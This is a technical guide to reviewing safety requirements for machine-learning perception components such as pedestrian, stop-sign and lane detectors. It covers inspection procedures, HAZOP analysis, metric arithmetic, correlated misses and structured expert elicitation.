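- the descriptions of the environment [B], the system [C] and the ML component [D], including the ODD and its exclusions
- the allocated requirements [E], the ML safety requirements [H], and the reasons for each link and omission
- the hazard analysis and the list of assumptions
- a definition of each metric, including what testers count as one error
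- the source of each figure, including the people who proposed it
- reports of failures in operation, from this system or similar ones.

The last item comes from road-vehicle practice. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving AI safety requirements from, among other inputs, weaknesses that appeared while the system was in use.

Descriptions of the setting matter because experts without one tend to assume the setting they work in. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of models that predict deaths among intensive-care patients with COVID-19. The models' predictions are highly sensitive to each hospital's admission criteria, which change with demand and capacity. A doctor who receives only the list of requirements may judge whether the figures suit her own hospital.

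It is better for reviewers to judge the thresholds before they see the model's latest test scores. A reviewer who knows that the model detects 94% of pedestrians may struggle to argue that the 93% requirement should have been 99%.

Entry criteria prevent the panel from wasting time on an unfinished document. The criteria might be that each ML safety requirement has an identifier, a metric, stated conditions and a source, that no figure still reads "to be decided", and that nobody will edit the document during the review. The moderator can then pick three requirements and try to trace each one back to a hazard. If any trace fails, the document goes back to its authors.

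The moderator should also compare the length of the package with the time available. At ten pages an hour, a careful reader needs six hours for a 60-page package. A reviewer with only two hours should get a third of it, and the record should show which third.

### The six steps of a Fagan inspection

In 1976, Michael Fagan published a formal procedure for inspecting software documents. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues used it in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) to validate requirements for a system that brakes for pedestrians. They describe six steps, which a team can adapt as follows.

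1. **Planning.** The authors finish the document and invite the reviewers. The moderator checks the entry criteria and confirms that someone competent will examine each of the six questions.
2. **Overview.** The authors explain how the document is organised and introduce the checklist. Each reviewer receives a perspective that matches their expertise. The moderator repeats the instructions in writing for anyone who was absent.
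3. **Individual preparation.** Each reviewer reads alone and notes questions, problems and necessary improvements. They send their notes to the moderator before the meeting, without seeing anyone else's.
4. **Inspection meeting.** The panel goes through the whole document and compares its findings. The moderator compiles them into one record, called the inspection protocol. The panel decides what is wrong and leaves the solutions to the authors, since designing solutions could take up the whole meeting.
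5. **Rework.** The authors revise the document and link every change to a finding. They answer findings that they reject with written reasons.
6. **Follow-up.** Reviewers check the corrections to the problems they found. This is a useful safeguard because an author may have misunderstood a finding and corrected something else.

Borg and colleagues held the meeting two weeks after the individual reading began. Having reviewers read individually before they meet matters more than the length of the delay, because once a senior reviewer has said that the main problem is fog, the others will probably start looking for problems with fog and may not mention what they had noticed about children.

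Suppose the five reviewers of the crossing detector send in 9, 7, 6, 5 and 4 findings. The moderator merges duplicates among these 31 entries, which leaves 22 different findings. Discussion at the meeting adds three more, for a total of 25. The authors accept 19, reject four with reasons, and pass two to the system safety team because they concern the allocated requirements. At follow-up, reviewers approve 17 of the 19 corrections and return the other two.

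The moderator should keep the five original lists because the overlap between them helps to estimate how many problems the whole panel missed. A merged list of 25 problems doesn't show that overlap.

### Instructions for reading

The quality of the individual notes depends on what the moderator asks reviewers to do. Three common approaches are unguided reading, checklists and perspective-based reading. They lead to different findings when applied to, for instance, the AMLAS example requirement that the ML component must perform "as required" in "the defined range" of lighting.

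In unguided reading, the moderator asks for comments and lets each reviewer decide how to read. This takes no preparation and allows unexpected observations, but reviewers may all concentrate on the first few pages or on the topic they know best. A driver-safety engineer might read the lighting requirement and agree that lighting is important without examining the requirement further.

With a checklist, every reviewer answers the same questions. Asking "Does each range have limits and units?" would expose that "the defined range" means nothing unless another document defines it. But a checklist covers only what its author thought of, and a tired reviewer can tick the boxes without checking the requirements. This is harder when the questions need more than a yes or no, such as "What is the lowest light level at which the component must work, and where did you find it?"

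In perspective-based reading, each reviewer takes the role of someone who will depend on the requirements and produces something that person would need. The ML engineer, reading as a tester, tries to write three test cases for the lighting requirement. She cannot decide when a test has failed, because "as required" could refer to any of several figures. The test driver describes a journey on a winter afternoon in which the car leaves a tunnel and faces the low sun. The light rises from about 100 lux to tens of thousands of lux in around a second. Both levels may lie within the defined range, but the requirement does not specify how quickly the light can change.

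A checklist question about limits and units would not have led to that finding. But perspectives take longer to prepare, and reviewers may miss a problem that falls outside everyone's role. A sensible compromise is to give all reviewers a short checklist for basic defects and each reviewer a separate perspective. Borg and colleagues used both checklists and perspectives.

### HAZOP guide words for ML outputs

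The safety engineer's perspective can include a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a technique chemical engineers developed in the 1970s to find out how a plant might depart from its intended behaviour. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, 2022) describes the basic procedure. A team of experts divides the system into elements and combines short guide words such as "no", "more" and "late" with the attributes of each element. Each combination suggests a deviation, and the team considers its causes, its consequences and possible ways to reduce the risk.

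Qi and colleagues apply the technique to an underwater vehicle that uses an ML model to find its dock. For the flow of data from the camera to the classifier, they combine "no" with "action". If the camera sends nothing, the vehicle takes no action and the current may carry it into an unsafe area. One of their remedies is a second guidance system that uses sound. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) notes that engineers have also adapted HAZOP to perception in self-driving vehicles.

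The table below applies five guide words to the pedestrian detector's output. Its last column compares each deviation with the AMLAS example requirements. The car travels at 50 km/h and, as in the earlier calculation, needs about 33 metres to stop.

| Output | Guide word | Deviation | Possible effect | Limit in the example requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | No | No box for a pedestrian who is there | The car does not brake | Accuracy of 0.93, if testers score each person |
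| False | More | A box where nobody is standing | The car brakes suddenly and the one behind hits it | Accuracy of 0.93, if testers also score empty frames |
| Misplaced | Other than | A box to one side of the pedestrian | The car treats someone on the road as if they were on the pavement | Position within 5 pixels |
| Late | Late | The first box appears at 30 metres instead of 50 | The car cannot stop in time | None |
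| Flickering | Less | The box appears in only some of the frames | The car loses track of the pedestrian | None |

The table shows at least three gaps in the requirements: they don't limit late detections, they don't limit flickering detections, and they use a single accuracy figure for both missed pedestrians and false alarms. Those two errors need separate limits because their consequences differ. For their own braking system, Borg and colleagues judged that a driver could usually compensate for a missed pedestrian by braking, but would have no chance to counteract unnecessary braking.

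Numbers from the rest of the system show what a limit on flickering should control. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. Its tracker remembers detected objects but drops one after nine consecutive misses, and another five misses lead to a crash. In a test of 1,000 frames, 14 misses are a miss rate of only 1.4%, but they cause a crash if they occur in a row at the wrong moment. A detector that repeatedly misses eight frames and finds the vehicle in the ninth has a miss rate of 89%, yet the tracker never drops the vehicle. That detector is still undesirable, so the requirements must limit both consecutive misses and the overall miss rate.

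The team should agree what each guide word means before it starts. Stefanakos and colleagues used SHARD, a related method for computer systems with the guide words "omission", "commission", "early", "late" and "value". They rewrote each definition for a robot that helps people, so that "early" included moving before the task was ready. In the detector table, "less" means fewer frames, but the team could also apply it to the size of the box. The AMLAS rule allows boxes to be at most 10% too large but sets no lower limit. If a person fills 40 by 100 pixels, a box of 20 by 50 would satisfy the rule while leaving out most of the person.

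A full study can become very long. Five deviations, 12 weather and lighting conditions and four types of road user make 240 combinations, which would take 12 hours at three minutes each. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns of this problem and adds that success depends greatly on the analysts' ability and how well they work together. The safety engineer can save time by drafting the table alone beforehand. The domain experts then identify the conditions that would change the consequences, and the panel discusses those.

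HAZOP can also miss invalid requirements. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) explains that the method rests on the theory that deviations from the intended design or operation cause dangerous events. If the intended design or operation is itself wrong, there may be no deviation to find. The panel needs its other questions to catch errors such as a 50-metre detection distance for a car travelling at 80 km/h.

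### Dissent and exit criteria

Reviewers will sometimes disagree, and a vote is a poor way to settle disagreements. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which three retinal specialists labelled images used to evaluate an ML model. The model had 30% fewer errors when measured against labels the specialists agreed on through adjudication than against labels based on their majority vote. The study concerned labels, so the figure does not apply to requirements, but voting on requirements calls for the same caution because the reviewer in the minority may be the only one who has seen the relevant case.

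Suppose four reviewers accept the team's decision to exclude snow from the ODD, and the test driver objects. The moderator should first ask what would settle the question:

- If they disagree about a fact, such as how often it snows on the route, someone should check the weather records.
- If they understand the requirement differently, the authors should rewrite it and ask both sides to read it again.
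- If they disagree about how much risk is acceptable, the person responsible for that risk should decide and sign a written explanation.

The test driver should write the objection in his own words and say what evidence would change his mind. The moderator should not be able to close the objection just because the meeting has run out of time. If the responsible person overrules it, the objection should stay in the validation results next to the reasons for overruling it, so that a later reader can judge both.

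The team should also agree exit criteria before the review, when nobody knows which ones will be inconvenient. For example, it might require that at least two people read every requirement, including one who did not help write it. Reviewers must have confirmed every correction, and each remaining finding needs an owner and a deadline. No finding may remain open if it concerns a hazard that could kill someone. The team might repeat the inspection if rework changes more than a fifth of the requirements. If rework changed nine of 24 (38%), the panel would effectively have approved a different document from the final one.

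The verdict can be more detailed than pass or fail. *R-BED* gives each claim one of four statuses: supported within stated bounds, refuted, unresolved or not applicable. A claim is unresolved if, for example, the evidence is inadequate or the people who produced it are not independent enough, and the framework specifies that unresolved does not mean safe. A panel could give a status to each of its six questions. For instance, it might find the translation supported for version 3 of the requirements but leave the operating conditions unresolved until someone has checked the snowfall records. Once the document meets the exit criteria, the team freezes it as the version that later stages depend on.

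### Signs that the review has become a formality

A review can follow all six steps and still achieve very little. The most obvious warning sign is a lack of findings. If five people read 24 new requirements and none has a question, they probably did not read closely, though a competent panel may have nothing to add on its third reading of a short document. A long list of findings can be just as worrying if every entry concerns spelling or layout.

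Missing individual notes are another bad sign, since they suggest that people first opened the document at the meeting. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, a German industry association, says verbal statements are not enough as evidence of compliance with ISO 26262. An assessor should therefore ask for the notes and check their dates. Very similar notes also need an explanation. If all five reviewers gave the document to the same AI model and submitted its comments, their agreement would be weak evidence of their own judgement.

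Approval by seniority is harder to detect, because the signature of a medical director or chief engineer looks impressive. In the analysis that BMJ Group describes, 11 NHS organisations had made clinical safety part of a senior leader's job. The researchers point out that senior leaders have the least time for this work, which also limits the experience they gain. An assessor can compare the most senior reviewer's notes with the meeting record. If that reviewer wrote no notes and spoke first, and nobody disagreed, the review may contain only one opinion. Asking the most junior reviewer to speak first makes this less likely.

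The moderator can also test the panel directly. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes exercises to check whether decision-makers understand a system and its risks. In one, they search a plausible analysis for two or three serious planted errors, without knowing how many there are. In another, they have 90 minutes to apply guide words without automated help and look for objections that nobody has yet recorded. They also predict how a change to the system would shift its hazards.

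For the crossing detector, the moderator could change "50 metres" to "15 metres" in one requirement, remove the lower limit from a lighting range and delete a hazard that has no other protection. The moderator would record these changes in a sealed list so that they can all be reversed afterwards. If the reviewers find none of the three, their approval of the other requirements deserves little weight. The moderator could also ask each reviewer which requirement would worry them most if the speed limit rose from 50 to 80 km/h. A reviewer who has understood the document should soon name the detection distance.

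## Checking performance thresholds and operating ranges

Reviewers can check much of a performance threshold with a calculator. Two York papers show enough of their working to allow this, Paterson and colleagues in a stop-sign example and Shahbeigi and colleagues in a lane-centring example. Both examples illustrate a method, so their figures aren't a specification for a real car. Reviewers who redo such calculations should label which figures are their own and which are the authors', because the authors can answer only for the figures they published.

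### How average precision works

The stop-sign example has three allocated limits: detection in 95% of frames, false reports in fewer than 1%, and positions within 1.2 metres. It replaces all three with a mean average precision of at least 0.90.

*Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) explains how to calculate mean average precision. A detector gives every box it draws a confidence score, and the tester discards boxes that score below a chosen threshold. A remaining box counts as correct if it overlaps a real sign enough, which usually means an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5. IoU is the area that the drawn box and the true box share, divided by the total area they cover. The tester then calculates recall (the share of real signs found) and precision (the share of reported signs that are real). Repeating this at every confidence threshold gives a curve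 of precision against recall, and the area under it is the average precision. The "mean" is an average over types of object, which makes no difference when stop signs are the only type.

Suppose a test set contains ten signs and a detector draws ten boxes. The nine most confident boxes are correct and the tenth is a false alarm. Precision stays at 1 up to a recall of 0.9, where the curve ends because no threshold recovers the missing sign. The area under the curve is 0.9 × 1 = 0.90, so the model passes. If the false alarm had ranked ninth, the area would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.89, and the model would fail even though it found the same nine signs and raised only one false alarm.

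### What a score of 0.90 guarantees

Precision can't exceed 1, so the area under the precision-recall curve can't exceed the recall at which the curve ends. A score of 0.90 therefore guarantees only that the model finds about 90% of signs when it reports every box it draws, including low-confidence ones, whereas the allocated requirement is 95%.

The car will not run at that setting, because it would brake for too many false alarms. A model might have a precision of 1 up to a recall of 0.80, and a precision of 0.90 from there to a recall of 0.95. Its average precision is then 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.935, which passes comfortably. If the engineers set the threshold at the point where false alarms begin, the car finds 80% of signs.

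*ROD-Dataset* (2026), which tests detectors for a system that warns pedestrians of obstacles, uses recall at a fixed confidence threshold as its main measure. Developers need to recheck the threshold whenever they retrain the model. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025), the highest threshold at which a detector met the researchers' detection target varied greatly between training runs of the same design.

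The requirement also omits the IoU threshold. If a model detects every sign at an IoU of 0.72 and raises no false alarms, its average precision is 1.0 at the usual threshold of 0.5. Many benchmarks average the result over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. The model meets only five of these, so its score drops to 0.5.

Even the 95% limit can be read in two ways. Suppose a car passes 100 stop signs and records 40 frames of each. If the limit applies to all 4,000 frames together, the model can miss five signs completely and still meet it, while the car drives through five junctions without stopping. If the limit applies to each sign, the model must detect every sign in at least 38 of its 40 frames. Paterson and colleagues probably intend the second reading, since they discuss how many detections the car needs "per stop sign". Average precision pools the frames, so it doesn't distinguish between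 the two cases.

### False alarms and the share of frames with signs

A model can meet the limit on false detections even when most of its reports are wrong. Suppose a drive produces 10,000 frames, and 100 of them show a stop sign. The model detects the sign in 95 of these and falsely reports one in 98 of the other 9,900. Its detection rate is 95% and its false-detection rate is 0.99%, so it meets both limits. But only 95 of its 193 reports are correct, a precision of 0.49.

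The model's average precision could be almost anything up to about 0.95, depending on the confidence scores. If every false alarm scores lower than every real sign, average precision is 0.95 and the model passes. If the two are evenly mixed, precision stays near 0.49 along the whole precision-recall curve and average precision is about 0.47. A model that meets the allocated limits may therefore fail on this metric, just as one that breaks them may pass.

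The result also depends on the test set. If half of the 10,000 frames showed a sign, the same model would find 4,750 signs and raise about 50 false alarms, so its precision would be 0.99. Paterson and colleagues require equal numbers of each type of road sign in the data, and expect the verification set to contain more difficult cases than a normal drive would. Both aims are sensible for training and testing, but neither reproduces the mix on the road. A reviewer should ask what share of the test frames will contain a stop sign, because the figure of 0.90 is hard to interpret without it.

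The 1% limit on false reports needs its own check. At ten frames a second, a car processes 36,000 frames an hour, so an error rate just under 1% would produce nearly 360 false reports an hour. That may be harmless if the braking software waits for several reports in a row, but the limit is far too loose if the software brakes on a single one.

### Overlap in pixels and position in metres

*One Metric to Measure them All* (2020) points out that average precision treats all boxes that pass the IoU test alike, however well they fit. Whether the metric enforces the 1.2-metre limit therefore depends on how far off a passing box can be.

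The usual test, an IoU of at least 0.5, is strict enough for sideways position but not for distance if the car has one camera and judges distance from a sign's apparent size. If a sign is 0.75 metres wide and its box is the right size, the box can slide a third of its width, or 0.25 metres, to the side before its IoU falls to 0.5. That is less than the requirement allows. But a box centred on the sign with sides 71% of the correct length also has an IoU of 0.5, and it makes a sign at 80 metres appear to be at 113 metres. To keep the distance error within 1.2 metres, the sides would have to be correct to about 1.5%, which requires an IoU of roughly 0.97. Few testers would demand that, so another sensor would probably have to supply the distance.

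Measuring position in metres from the start is simpler. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) counts a detection as correct if its centre lies within a stated distance of the object's true centre, and reports hits, misses and false alarms at one fixed threshold. A team could do the same with the stop signs and test all three allocated limits directly, at the threshold the car will use. Average precision would still help developers compare models during training.

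### The lane-centring figures

Reviewers have more arithmetic to check in the lane-centring example. Shahbeigi and colleagues require the lane detector to go fewer than 94 consecutive frames without a detection, and conclude from this that it may report nothing in at most 0.798 of frames. The paper does not give the formula, but 0.798⁹⁴ is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, the failure probability they use elsewhere. This calculation is valid only if frames fail independently.

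Lane markings can be missing for many frames in a row, because paint wears away over a stretch of road and spray from a lorry can hide it for seconds. A single two-second gap in an hour exceeds the paper's limit of 94 frames, or 0.94 seconds. Yet that gap leaves the detector with nothing to report in fewer than 0.06% of the hour's frames, far below the permitted share of nearly 80%.

For wrong detections, Shahbeigi and colleagues assume errors persist. They start with an initial failure rate, increase it by a factor of 1.05 with each frame, and require the "cumulative failure probability" over 143 frames to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. They report that the initial rate must be under 0.027, or an accuracy of at least 0.973. The printed description fits several formulas, so a reviewer can try each.

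| Reviewer's reading of the model | Highest initial error rate | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the initial rate by 1.05 a total of 143 times | 5.6 × 10⁻¹³ | Over 0.999999999999 |
| Multiply 143 growing rates together | 0.027 | 0.973 |
| The same, but stop each rate at 1 | 0.243 | 0.757 |
| Multiply 143 equal rates together (independent frames) | 0.862 | 0.138 |

Only the second reading reproduces the published figure, but it can't be right because its rates are meant to be probabilities, and they pass 1 at the 76th frame and reach about 27 by the last. The third reading corrects this, and each rate makes sense as the chance that an error continues, given that it has lasted so far. It also gives a much more lenient answer than the paper does.

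The printed threshold of 0.757 matches one reading of the formula, but that does not make it a safe requirement. The result depends heavily on the growth factor, which the paper does not justify. With growth of 10% per frame instead of 5%, the third reading requires an accuracy of 0.860, and with 20% it requires 0.932. Recorded drives could show how quickly errors become persistent. Until someone measures this, the reviewer should leave the threshold unresolved.

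Shahbeigi and colleagues finally adopt an accuracy of 0.889 instead of the calculated 0.973, citing other safeguards. This allows errors in 11.1% of frames, about four times the calculated limit of 2.7%. To make up the difference, the safeguards must correct about three-quarters of the errors, but the paper doesn't include a figure for how many they correct. A reviewer could record the finding as "Show that the lane tracker and other safeguards correct at least 76% of detection errors, or return to an accuracy of 0.973."

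The time units also need checking. The vehicle analysis allows the perception system 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ failures an hour, whereas the paper applies a failure probability of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 143 frames, or 1.43 seconds. An hour contains about 2,500 such periods. If each has that probability of failure, the hourly figure is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, roughly 300 times the allowed rate. The 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ may be intended as an hourly figure throughout, but then the calculation over 143 frames needs a conversion.

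The limit on position error has the wrong units, and it applies to the average of the squared errors for the left and right markings. If the left marking is exactly right and the right one is 1.1 metres out, the squared errors are 0 and 1.21, and their average of 0.605 is within the limit of 0.66. Converting the limit to 0.44 square metres would fix the units but not the averaging. A separate limit on each marking, in metres, would fix both. The metric also covers only markings that the model has correctly detected, so it doesn't count missed ones.

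### When one miss makes the next more likely

Whether errors in different frames are independent depends on their cause. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, contrast two causes of an oncoming car appearing in the wrong place. They treat errors caused by rain as independent because rain disturbs each frame differently, whereas a car with an unusually reflective surface causes the same error in frame after frame.

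In their own example, a laser-based detector must not lose a stopped car ahead, and they calculate the chance of at least 14 misses in up to 55 frames. In ordinary scenes, the detector missed the car in 5.2% of 1,479 frames. In crowded scenes, it missed the car in 4.5% of only 67 frames, so they used a cautious upper limit of 11.0%. Assuming independence, they put the overall chance of a dangerous series of misses at about 1 in 10,000. Crowded scenes account for nearly nine-tenths of that, mainly because of the small sample.

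Salay and colleagues say that it is reasonable to assume misses are independent for typical cars but not for unusual ones, which the detector may miss every time. If one stopped car in 1,000 were of such a type, these cars alone would make the chance of a dangerous series of misses 1 in 1,000, ten times the paper's total. The average miss rate would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points, too little for a tester to notice.

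Pai accepts that the images in the runway-sign example are not independent either, but argues that the independence assumption is used only to set the requirement, and that testers must verify the requirement with realistic sequences. This defence holds if the tests include the limit on missing a whole sign, which is 2 in 10,000, but not if they measure only the 10% limit for single images, since a model can meet that limit and still miss the same signs every time.

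Testing the two limits takes different amounts of data. Pai calculates that estimating the error rate for single images to within 1.2 percentage points takes at least 26,393 independent images. Twelve images of one sign don't count as 12 independent images. To show with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than 2 signs in 10,000, testers would need about 15,000 separate approaches to signs without a miss.

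The reviewer can test for independence quickly, and with much less data, by asking how often the model also misses the frame after a missed one. If the model misses 10% of frames and the misses are independent, that rate should also be about 10%. If that rate were 80%, the chance of missing a sign in all 12 images would be about 0.1 × 0.8¹¹, or 0.9%, which is over 40 times Pai's limit. With independent misses, the chance would be one in a trillion.

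In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) used the same kind of model, in which the chance of a miss depends on whether the last frame was a miss. They simulated a car following another vehicle and varied the detection rate and the length of the gaps in detection. Raising the detection rate above about 75% did not prevent more collisions. The length of the gaps had a much greater effect. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), losing the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds led to collisions in 27.3% of simulated motorway runs.

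*Following the Flow* (2026), a paper on detecting small moving objects, measures the longest run of missed detections as a fraction of the time the object is present. A requirement can set a limit on this metric, but that limit would still allow frequent short gaps in tracking. Such gaps were dangerous when Piazzoni and colleagues simulated a pedestrian walking across the road, because the car treated the pedestrian as a new object after each gap and could not work out their speed. A domain expert can help identify which limit each situation needs.

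### Setting the range of conditions

The stop-sign model must maintain an average precision of 0.90 across all 1,728 combinations of conditions, and domain experts help set the range of those conditions. But most of the levels are described in words rather than numbers, so two people could both approve "high" rain while having different amounts of rain in mind.

| Feature | Levels in the paper | What an expert should ask |
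|---|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high | How many millimetres an hour is "high"? |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high | How far can a driver see? |
| Glare angle | None, 0, 30, 60 | Does this include headlamps, or only the sun? |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark | Does "dark" mean a lit street or an unlit lane? |
| Obscuration | None, 10%, 50% | What should the car do if a hedge hides 70% of the sign? |
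| Damage | None, minor, severe | Is a faded sign damaged? What about one that has turned on its post? |

Experts can also remove combinations that won't occur. If "glare" means sunlight, it can't happen in the dark, which rules out 432 of the 1,728 combinations. But a test driver might object that oncoming headlamps cause glare at night. The team would then have to keep those combinations or give headlamp glare a separate entry.

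Testing the remaining combinations takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that the model finds at least 95% of signs in one combination, a tester needs 59 different signs and no misses. Testing all 1,728 combinations this way would take more than 100,000 signs. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) describes a tool that measures how well a test set covers combinations of a chosen number of features. The stop-sign table has only 183 pairs of levels from different features, and one test image can cover 15 of them. But a test set can cover rain with darkness without including a damaged sign in those conditions, so experts should name the larger combinations that worry them.

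The tool can also propose new combinations of conditions to test, and Sahu and Carlan give the example of sun, snow and a rainbow. They advise filtering these proposals by how likely the conditions are and how hard it is to collect images of them. People who know the route are the obvious choice to judge how likely the conditions are.

It also matters whether the requirement applies to each condition separately or to all of them together. If thick fog affects 5% of frames, a model that finds 20% of the signs in those frames and 94% in the rest still finds just over 90% overall. Paterson and colleagues test fog separately and show an illustrative model that falls below 0.90 when an artificial fog setting exceeds 0.5. They suggest that this is acceptable if normal operation stays below that setting. Reviewers can judge this only after someone has matched the 0.5 setting to a visibility in metres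 and compared that visibility with weather records for the route.

Fog can also make a confidence threshold that engineers chose in clear weather unreliable. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews two studies that set thresholds on ordinary data and then tested them in changed conditions. It concludes that such changes mainly cause detectors to miss more, and that neither study's method guarantees a miss rate in the new conditions. Reviewers should therefore ask for recall in each important condition, measured at the threshold the car actually uses.

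### Asking experts for numbers

When no record exists, the team must ask experts for a figure, such as the heaviest rain the car will drive through in a year. Structured elicitation is a set of methods for questioning experts so that others can check how they reached their answers.

In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer separately and give their reasons. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers over several rounds. Because the experts don't know who gave which answer, a senior member has less influence than in a meeting.

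Delphi tends to produce agreement, which can hide useful information. Suppose five experts first estimate the heaviest rain at 10, 15, 20, 25 and 60 mm an hour, then answer 18, 20, 20, 22 and 25 in the second round. The median is still 20, and the group looks more certain even though it has learned nothing new about the weather. The expert who first wrote 60 may have driven the route in a cloudburst. The facilitator should keep the first-round answers and ask why that expert changed their mind.

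Roger Cooke's classical model tests the experts. As well as the question that matters, they answer "seed questions" from their own field, to which the analyst already knows the answers. For rain, a seed question might be how much fell at a particular weather station in its wettest hour last year. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The expert should believe that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below the low value, a 45% chance of falling between the low and middle values, a 45% chance of falling between the middle and high values, and a 5% chance of falling above the high value.

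The calibration score compares these percentages with how often the true answers fell in each range. If *s* is the observed share in a range and *p* the expected share, the analyst adds up *s* ln(*s*/*p*) over the four ranges and multiplies by twice the number of questions. A chi-squared test with three degrees of freedom converts the result into the score, which is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The information score is higher when an expert's ranges are narrower. It adds up *p* ln(*p*/*r*), where *r* is the share of the whole plausible scale that each range occupies. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores.

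Two invented experts have each answered ten seed questions. The scale for rain runs from 0 to 100 mm an hour, and each expert's answers about rain are as precise as that expert's answers typically are.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Low, middle and high values for rain (mm/h) | 10, 30, 60 | 28, 30, 33 |
| True seed answers in the four ranges | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.002 |
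| Information score | 0.41 | 2.40 |
| Share of the weight | 99% | 1% |

Six of the ten true answers fell outside Expert B's ranges, although B sounds more knowledgeable. Many analysts would set a minimum calibration score, such as 0.05, and give B no weight.

How the analyst combines the answers can matter as much as the weights. Averaging the two high values gives 46.5 mm an hour. Averaging the two probability distributions equally and then finding the high value gives about 59, close to A's answer. Averaging the high values is quicker and often used, but here it would remove a fifth of the range the model has to handle.

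### The evidence for weighting experts by performance

The main argument for testing experts is that many of them perform badly. In 33 professional studies since 2006, 227 of the 320 experts had calibration scores below 0.05, and half scored below 0.005. Yet 25 of the 33 studies included at least one expert above 0.05, so the analysts had someone to rely on. Colleagues' opinions are a poor way to find that person, because in the few studies where experts rated one another, the ratings were negatively correlated with performance.

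Weighting experts by performance gave the best combined score in 26 of the 33 studies. Equal weighting was best in three, and averaging the experts' values was best in four. These comparisons are biased towards performance weighting because the analysts used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result. When researchers set the weights on some questions and tested them on the others, performance weighting still did better overall, but its calibration fell. People who use the method also produced nearly all the data, so more independent studies would help.

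A short test can't separate experts very finely. If three of the ten true answers fall outside an expert's 90% ranges, for example one below and two above, the calibration score can still be about 0.3, far above the usual minimum. Yet those ranges may contain the truth only 70% of the time. Good seed questions are also hard to find. They must come from the expert's own field, because performance on general-knowledge questions does not predict performance in that field. Sessions usually take several hours, and few analysts have the experience to run them.

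In a review of ML requirements, this effort makes sense for perhaps two or three figures that could change a threshold and that nobody can look up or measure. The growth factor in the lane-centring example doesn't qualify, because reviewers can get it from recorded drives. A probability such as 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ doesn't qualify either, because it is far beyond anyone's experience.

### Deciding how much risk is tolerable

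The classical model can't help decide how many missed stop signs are acceptable, because there is no true answer to score the experts against. Paterson and colleagues suggest comparison with a careful and competent human driver, which would give a permitted number of misses per 1,000 miles. Dividing that by the number of signs on those roads gives a limit for each sign. They give no figures for these steps, so a reviewer can't check where the 95% came from.

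The missing calculation could start with the responsible manager accepting one missed stop sign in 10,000 miles. If the car passes 200 stop signs in every 1,000 miles, it passes 2,000 in that distance and may miss one of them. If the 95% limit applies to all frames together, the model may miss one sign in 20, or 100 times as many. The experts can check the number of signs and say what human drivers achieve, ideally from measurements, and what usually happens when a driver misses a sign on these roads.

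Aviation regulators have already made part of this decision. Pai's calculation starts from official guidance that allows a failure with "minor" effects, such as slightly more work for the crew, once in 1,000 flight hours. Someone must still decide whether a missing alert is minor. In Pai's example it is, because the pilots are watching for the signs themselves and the alert is an additional protection. If crews relied on the alert and stopped looking, the classification would no longer be justified, and neither would the 10% limit for each image, which depends on it. An experienced pilot can judge better than the model's developers how likely crews are to do this.

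## Estimating what the reviewers have missed

A panel that reports 25 problems has done well if the requirements contained 28 and badly if they contained 100. Nobody knows the total at the time of the review, but two methods give a rough idea of it. Experiments with documents whose defects the researchers already knew show what share of the defects a typical panel finds. Capture-recapture, a statistical method from wildlife research, estimates the total for a particular review from the overlap between the reviewers' lists.

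The experiments used documents for conventional software, such as cash machines and cruise control. ML safety requirements can contain other kinds of mistake, such as a metric that hides missed pedestrians, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

### How many defects reviewers find

Porter, Votta and Basili (*Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, 1995) tested three ways of reading requirements on 48 graduate students. Porter and Votta (*Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*) then repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies.

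Teams of three reviewed a 24-page document for a water-level monitoring system, which had 42 known faults, and a 31-page document for a car's cruise control, which had 26. Each person read alone for up to two hours, and then the team met for up to two hours. Some teams read without guidance and others used a checklist. In the remaining teams, each member followed a written procedure for finding one class of fault, such as missing functions.

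Professional teams that read without guidance or with a checklist found an average of 21% of the known faults, and those that used the specialised procedures found 38%. The students found 35% and 51%, respectively. The most successful professional team missed 19 of the 42 faults in the water-level document. The least successful found three of the 26 in the cruise-control document.

Professionals found about 16% of the faults with the checklist and 26% without any guidance, although each figure comes from only four inspections. The specialised procedures covered about half the faults that the checklist did, yet the teams using them found more faults. A moderator with little time to prepare might therefore do better to write one specific task for each reviewer than a long list of general questions.

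The students may have outperformed the professionals because they were taking a course in formal methods and most of each document was in a formal notation. A clinician reading a requirement about mean average precision could be at a similar disadvantage.

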